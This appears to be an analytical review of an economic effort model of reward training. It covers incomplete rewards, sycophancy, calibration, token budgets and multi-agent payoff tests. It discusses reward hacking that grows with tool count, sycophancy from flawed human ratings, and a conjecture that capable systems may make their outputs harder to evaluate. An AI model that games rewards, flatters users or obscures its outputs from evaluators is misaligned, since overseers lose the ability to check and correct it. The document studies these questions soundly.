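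Wang and Huang prove that such a system puts no more effort into an unevaluated quality than the principal would want, and strictly less under further conditions. Their distortion index explains why:

Dᵢ = w̃ᵢ/wᵢ = λrᵢ/wᵢ + (1−λ).

For an unevaluated quality, the first part of the index is zero, which leaves 1−λ, the lowest value the index can take. Such a quality cannot gain effort, because every quality with a higher index would then have to gain too, and the total would exceed the budget.

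Suppose two qualities have true weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and the effort budget is 1. If each quality is the square root of the effort spent on it, the ideal split is proportional to the squares of the weights, 0.36 to 0.16, or 69% to 31%. Now suppose the reward covers only the first quality, with r = 0.9, and λ is 0.5. The system's effective weights are then 0.75 and 0.2, so its split is 93% to 7%, and the indices are 1.25 and 0.5. Effort on the second quality falls by almost four fifths, but the principal's total value falls only from 0.72 to 0.68, because the first quality improves a little and the first units of effort on the second add the most value.

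Wang and Huang apply the index to sycophancy, in which an AI tells users what they want to hear. If the people whose judgements train the AI can't distinguish an uncomfortable truth from a pleasant error, the reward overvalues user satisfaction relative to accuracy. This raises the index for satisfaction, so the effort model predicts that the AI will put too much effort into pleasing the user.

### What the proof needs

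The index is a less reliable forecast than Wang and Huang claim. They state that an evaluated quality gets too little effort whenever its index is below 1. But when r is lowered from 0.9 to 0.3 in the worked case, the first quality's index drops to 0.75 while its share of effort is 84%, still well above the ideal 69%. The second quality's index is 0.5, and because the budget is fixed, whether a quality gets too little effort depends on how the two indices compare. The correct cutoff is the ratio of the value of extra budget under the two sets of weights, which is about 0.68 here.

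They also claim that a quality with a higher index gets more effort, provided the production functions are identical, but the true weights must be equal too. If the true weights are 0.9 and 0.1 and the reward covers only the second quality, with r = 0.3, the indices are 0.5 and 2, yet the first quality still gets 84% of the effort. Its ideal share was 99%, so the index does give the direction of the change.

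Wang and Huang accept that unequal production functions can change the ranking. For example, formatting may be easier to improve than factual accuracy. The main proposition is more robust than the ranking, because the argument about exceeding the budget holds for any separable functions with diminishing returns, equal or not, as long as every quality gets some effort.

Corner solutions, in which one quality gets no effort, cause more trouble. If output is linear in effort, which the model rules out, both the system's allocation in the original case and the ideal one are 100% to 0%, so the incomplete reward does no harm. Wang and Huang reply that corners only strengthen their conclusion, since the system abandons a quality. This is wrong when the principal would abandon that quality too, which can happen even with diminishing returns. Suppose total effort is 1, each quality is ln(1 + e), and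 the true weights are 0.8 and 0.2. When all effort goes to the first quality, the marginal value of effort is 0.4 there and 0.2 on the second, so the ideal and actual allocations are both 100% to 0%. The claims that the allocation must differ from the ideal and that the principal must lose therefore require a condition that rules out cases where both allocations are at the same corner.

Using the term (1−λ)wᵢ also means assuming that whatever drives the system apart from the evaluation weights qualities exactly as the principal does. A language model's habits before reward training come from its earlier data and may favour some unevaluated qualities over others. If they do, the unevaluated qualities no longer share a single index.

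### When one change improves several qualities

Whether the qualities can be raised separately matters most. In *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, a model can raise two features separately or produce something that raises both. Suppose the worked case with r = 0.9 includes such a shared activity, and a unit of it does as much for each quality as 0.8 units of separate work. The ideal is then to put the whole budget into the shared activity, and the system does so even though its reward is incomplete. Moving effort to separate work on the evaluated quality would gain 0.2 per unit on that quality and lose 0.8 on the other. The gain is weighted by 0.75 and the loss by 0.2, so the loss is larger (0.16 against 0.15). The incomplete reward distorts behaviour again only if a unit of the shared activity is worth less than about 0.79 units of separate work.

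Wang and Huang reply that unevaluated qualities may "free-ride" on correlated ones, but that some underinvestment persists as long as the correlation is imperfect. In the example, the system could raise either quality alone, so the correlation is imperfect, yet the underinvestment disappears. Underinvestment depends instead on whether the best way to raise the score is also the best way to serve the principal.

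The model also leaves out conflicts between qualities that aren't evaluated. A reward for short answers may improve readability but remove important warnings, yet the model gives readability and the inclusion of warnings the same index.

### More tools

The fifth axiom supports a second proposition, about agents that use tools. If half of all pairs of tools interact, ten tools create at least 32 dimensions of quality and a hundred create at least 2,575. Evaluation that grows by a fixed amount per tool will therefore cover a shrinking share of these dimensions. Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what the designer wanted, becomes more severe without limit as tools are added.

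The axiom implies that coverage falls, but not that severity rises. Suppose all qualities have equal true weights and square-root production, λ is 0.5, and the reward covers two qualities at their true weights. The principal then loses about 5% of the achievable value when there are four qualities in total, but only about 1% when there are a hundred, because the two evaluated qualities are a small part of the total and the system still divides most of its effort evenly among the others. If the reward weights are instead scaled to sum to the same total as the true weights, the loss rises from about 11% with four qualities to 73% with a hundred. Whether severity rises therefore depends on how much of its effort the system puts into the evaluated qualities as the total number of qualities grows.

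A developer might also score the final result, such as whether an agent booked the right flight, and so reward every tool interaction that the booking required. Wang and Huang answer that a single score compresses all the qualities into one number. That makes it hard to tell which interaction went wrong, but so does any weighted sum of reward terms. Their own model assumes that a system can respond to each term in such a sum.

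The paper adds two conjectures. Beyond some level of capability, a system may find it worthwhile to make its outputs harder to evaluate, and its principal may then be worse off with a more capable system. The paper acknowledges that its arguments for these are only partial. It also reports no experiments testing its propositions, though it proposes some, such as giving the same model larger sets of tools and measuring qualities that the evaluation ignores.

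### An omitted quality in practice

Experiments on calibration test part of the main proposition. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, and a reward for correct answers does not measure it. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, first with that reward alone and then with an added term for calibration.

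| Reward | Accuracy, trained task | Calibration error, trained task | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

As the effort model predicts, calibration was far worse when it was not rewarded than when it was. Without the reward, it still improved somewhat on the trained task but got worse on the other tasks. The improvement probably occurred because a model that is always confident has a smaller calibration error once it is right more often.

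The explanation from a shared budget does less well. If calibration and accuracy competed for effort, paying for calibration should have cost a good deal of accuracy, but it cost less than one percentage point on the trained task. Damani and colleagues prove that for the ideal policy it costs nothing. Their added term is −(c − a)², where c is the stated confidence and a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected total reward is

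p² − (c − p)².

The model maximises its expected reward by stating its true chance of being right, c = p, and giving the answer with the highest p. This result depends on the form of the term. With a logarithmic penalty, a calibrated answer that is right half the time has an expected reward of about −0.19, while an answer that is certainly wrong, given with zero confidence, has a reward of 0. The model could then earn more reward by choosing a wrong answer over one that might be right.

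*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* found a larger loss of accuracy in practice. It compared the combined reward with a method that applies the correctness reward to the reasoning and the calibration reward only to the tokens that state the confidence. Separating the rewards raised accuracy on five mathematics tests by an average of 4.3%, matching training on correctness alone. A fixed budget of effort can't explain this, since changing which tokens receive the credit adds no effort. The paper attributes the combined reward's lower accuracy to conflicting gradients.

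### Whether computation is a shared budget

Wang and Huang justify the budget by pointing out that all inference uses finite computation. But a limit on computation, like a limit on answer length, makes qualities compete only if the limit binds and they all draw on the same limited resource.

Reasoning models often use far fewer tokens than their limit allows. *ReasonLab* (2026) found that models on a medium setting used between 590 and 1,611 reasoning tokens per multiple-choice question, 7% to 20% of what they were allowed. Raising the limit from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens improved accuracy by 0.5 to 2.1 percentage points. A limit does matter when it is well below what a model would normally use. According to *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025), Phi-4-reasoning normally used about 6,066 tokens on basic mathematics problems, and capping it at 1,024 lowered its accuracy from 72.2%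 to 53.5%.

The assumption of diminishing returns has some support. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) reports that higher effort settings often use more reasoning for small gains in accuracy. The assumption that more effort always helps has less support. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted hidden labels on statements from climate reports. Its accuracy rose from 41.7% without reasoning to 45.0% with a budget of 64 to 192 tokens, then fell back to 41.7% with the maximum of 24,576. On a second dataset, any reasoning made it less accurate.

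Researchers also disagree about whether different qualities compete for tokens. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds no consensus on whether shorter reasoning makes answers less safe. Some studies report that longer reasoning helps a model correct itself, while others get comparable safety from short or template-based reasoning. *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) trains with both a safety reward and a length penalty, on a dataset it describes as able to improve safety while preserving performance in mathematics and coding.

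Training can also change how much a model gets done within a fixed budget. In *SmartThinker* (2025), a model trained to reason concisely attempted an average of 12.2 competition problems within a total of about 16,000 tokens, compared with 4.2 for DeepSeek-R1-7B. But Wang and Huang hold the production functions fixed, as economists usually do when modelling a manager who already knows her job.

### Exams with one token budget

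A model has a real shared budget when it must answer several questions within one token limit. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, gave seven reasoning models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions. Each model saw all the questions and their point values at once and could work on them in any order. The effort model predicts that a question worth more points will get more tokens, other things being equal. To test this, the researchers assigned points at random, regardless of difficulty or position.

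| Questions | Correlation of tokens with position | Correlation of tokens with points | Questions that open models seriously attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.17 | 0.00 | 80% |
| 10 | −0.38 | +0.04 | 61% |
| 20 | −0.48 | +0.11 | 40% |

The models mostly worked through the exam in order and had few tokens left for the later questions. Point values hardly affected how they spent their tokens. In ten-question exams, models spent 32% of their reasoning tokens on questions that the same model had failed even when given the question alone and up to 40,960 tokens. When the hard questions came first and were worth the least, the two strongest models still tended to work in order and scored 16 to 19 percentage points lower than when the easy, valuable questions came first.

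Telling the models to plan their budget led the open models to attempt more questions, up from 40% to 54% in the longest exams, but did not make them favour the valuable ones. The token counts per question are approximate, because Fan and colleagues had to infer from markers in the reasoning which question a model was working on, but the pattern also appeared on questions about computer code.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *$R^3$-Bench*, tested whether models could have divided their budget better. Each exam had six equally valuable problems in mathematics, programming or abstract reasoning. The budget was 20% or 80% of what each model used without a limit, measured in tokens or, for agents with tools, in actions. The researchers ran each problem separately at several budget levels and used the success rates to calculate the best division of the same total. Across 72 combinations of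 model, setting, budget and subject, this calculated division beat the model's own in 71 and tied it in one.

The calculation uses success rates that no model could have had in advance, so part of the gap comes from missing information rather than poor allocation. Missing information can't easily explain the effect of problem order, however. Without tools and at the tighter budget, models spent between 20.5% and 52.9% of their output on the first problem, although the order was random and an equal share would be about 17%. Agents with tools usually came closer to the calculated division, and Claude Opus 4.8 matched it on mathematics at the tighter budget.

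Imposing scheduling rules on the agents had mixed results. One rule made agents take a first step on every problem before working further on any of them. It raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average score on programming from 2.60 to 4.10 problems out of six, but lowered GLM-5.2's on mathematics from 4.48 to 4.04. The experimenters suggest that early steps are more useful in programming because running the code shows which problems deserve more work.

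These experiments tested how models respond to points listed in a prompt, and a training algorithm might still respond to reward weights that a model ignores when it reads them. The experiments do show that a system can have a real budget, see the point values and choose freely, yet not divide its effort as the economic model predicts.

### When "as if" is too easy

A defender of the effort model could reply that an AI which works through the questions in order behaves as if the early ones were worth more. We can then still claim that the AI maximizes something, but we can no longer predict that its effort follows the points.

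Wang and Huang propose testing the as-if claim with the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP). Roughly, if a system chooses allocation A when it could have afforded B, it should not later choose B when A would have cost less. The economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of choices passes this test exactly when some utility function could explain them. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes how to test a language model this way by giving it a role, prices and an income, and asking it to divide the income among goods or its time among tasks. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that language models look rational in some narrow domains and fragile in others, and that nobody has yet run the test on policies trained with the newer alignment objectives it reviews.

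A system can pass the test perfectly while ignoring the reward weights, so a perfect result would not confirm the effort model. Suppose a system always uses 60% of its tokens on the first of two questions and 40% on the second. Its choices maximize x₁^0.6 · x₂^0.4, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts of work on the two questions, so they pass the test however many tokens a unit of work on each question takes. They would pass even if the second question were worth a hundred times as much as the first. The effort model also requires the choices to follow the reward weights according to the formula for w̃ᵢ.

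Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested an exact prediction made in advance. A model can earn 0.35 by answering a question of its own. It can instead give up that 0.35 and a further k to discover a danger to another agent, which lets the team succeed. Success is worth 1, of which the model gets a share α, so the model gains from looking up the danger only if α is greater than 0.35 + k. If k is 0.10, for example, the model should switch once its share exceeds 45%.

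Malenfant varied the costs and shares over 3,015 decisions per model. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Nemotron-3 Ultra switched very close to the predicted boundary, with average errors of 0.013, 0.030 and 0.024. Sol never paid for the information just below the boundary and always paid just above it. This is the best evidence for the as-if defence, and it comes from a situation much like the manager's, in which the model could read the costs and payoffs before choosing.

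The other two models had no switching point within the range tested. Muse Spark 1.1 paid more often when its share was larger, but paid more than half the time throughout. Fable 5 paid in 97.9% of the cases where paying lowered its own payoff, although it always identified the better payoff correctly. In its written explanations, it sometimes acknowledged the loss and prioritised protecting the other agent. Opus switched near the boundary but still paid in 46.3% of such cases. An economist could add concern for others to these models' objectives, but would first have to observe their behaviour to know how much.

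Malenfant also used an automatic method to improve Muse's instructions for the full game. Team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the share of decisions in which Muse paid for information fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. In that version of the game, the dangerous option always had the highest advertised value, so Muse could avoid it without paying for information. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant removed this pattern and to zero when he reversed it. The effort model would have predicted that Muse would divide its effort differently, but the optimized instructions let Muse earn the reward without that effort.

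### Which predictions survive

| Prediction | Result | Conditions and exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| The best weights can differ from what the principal values | Holds | Employers adjust for noise and poor measures, developers for training results |
| An easy measure can improve more than a heavier, harder one | Holds | The scoring and the algorithm affect which measure is easy |
| Raising a weight does not lower the score on that term | Holds under conditions | The policy must maximize the objective, with everything else unchanged |
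| An unevaluated quality ends up worse than the principal would want | Holds under conditions | It must compete or conflict with what the reward covers, and fails if one change serves both |
| Doubling every weight pushes training further | Holds under conditions | Needs a fixed KL penalty or a limited run, without rescaling of rewards |
| Adding an unrelated term takes effort from the old ones | Holds under conditions | Needs a binding limit, such as a cap on divergence, a full network or a short answer |
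| A small change in weight causes a small change in behaviour | Holds under conditions | Needs diminishing returns or an average over varied prompts |
| A system pays a stated cost only when its own stated reward is larger | Holds under conditions | Three of Malenfant's five models switched near the predicted point |
| More tools make reward hacking worse | Unsettled | Depends on how reward weights change as tasks grow, and Wang and Huang report no test |
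| The same weights on the same measures produce the same priorities | Fails | Normalization, the algorithm and the starting model all change the result |
| Noise in a measure does not affect the response to given weights | Fails | Under GRPO, a noisier term takes up more of the training signal |
| Questions worth more points get more tokens | Fails | Point values had almost no effect in Fan and colleagues' exams |
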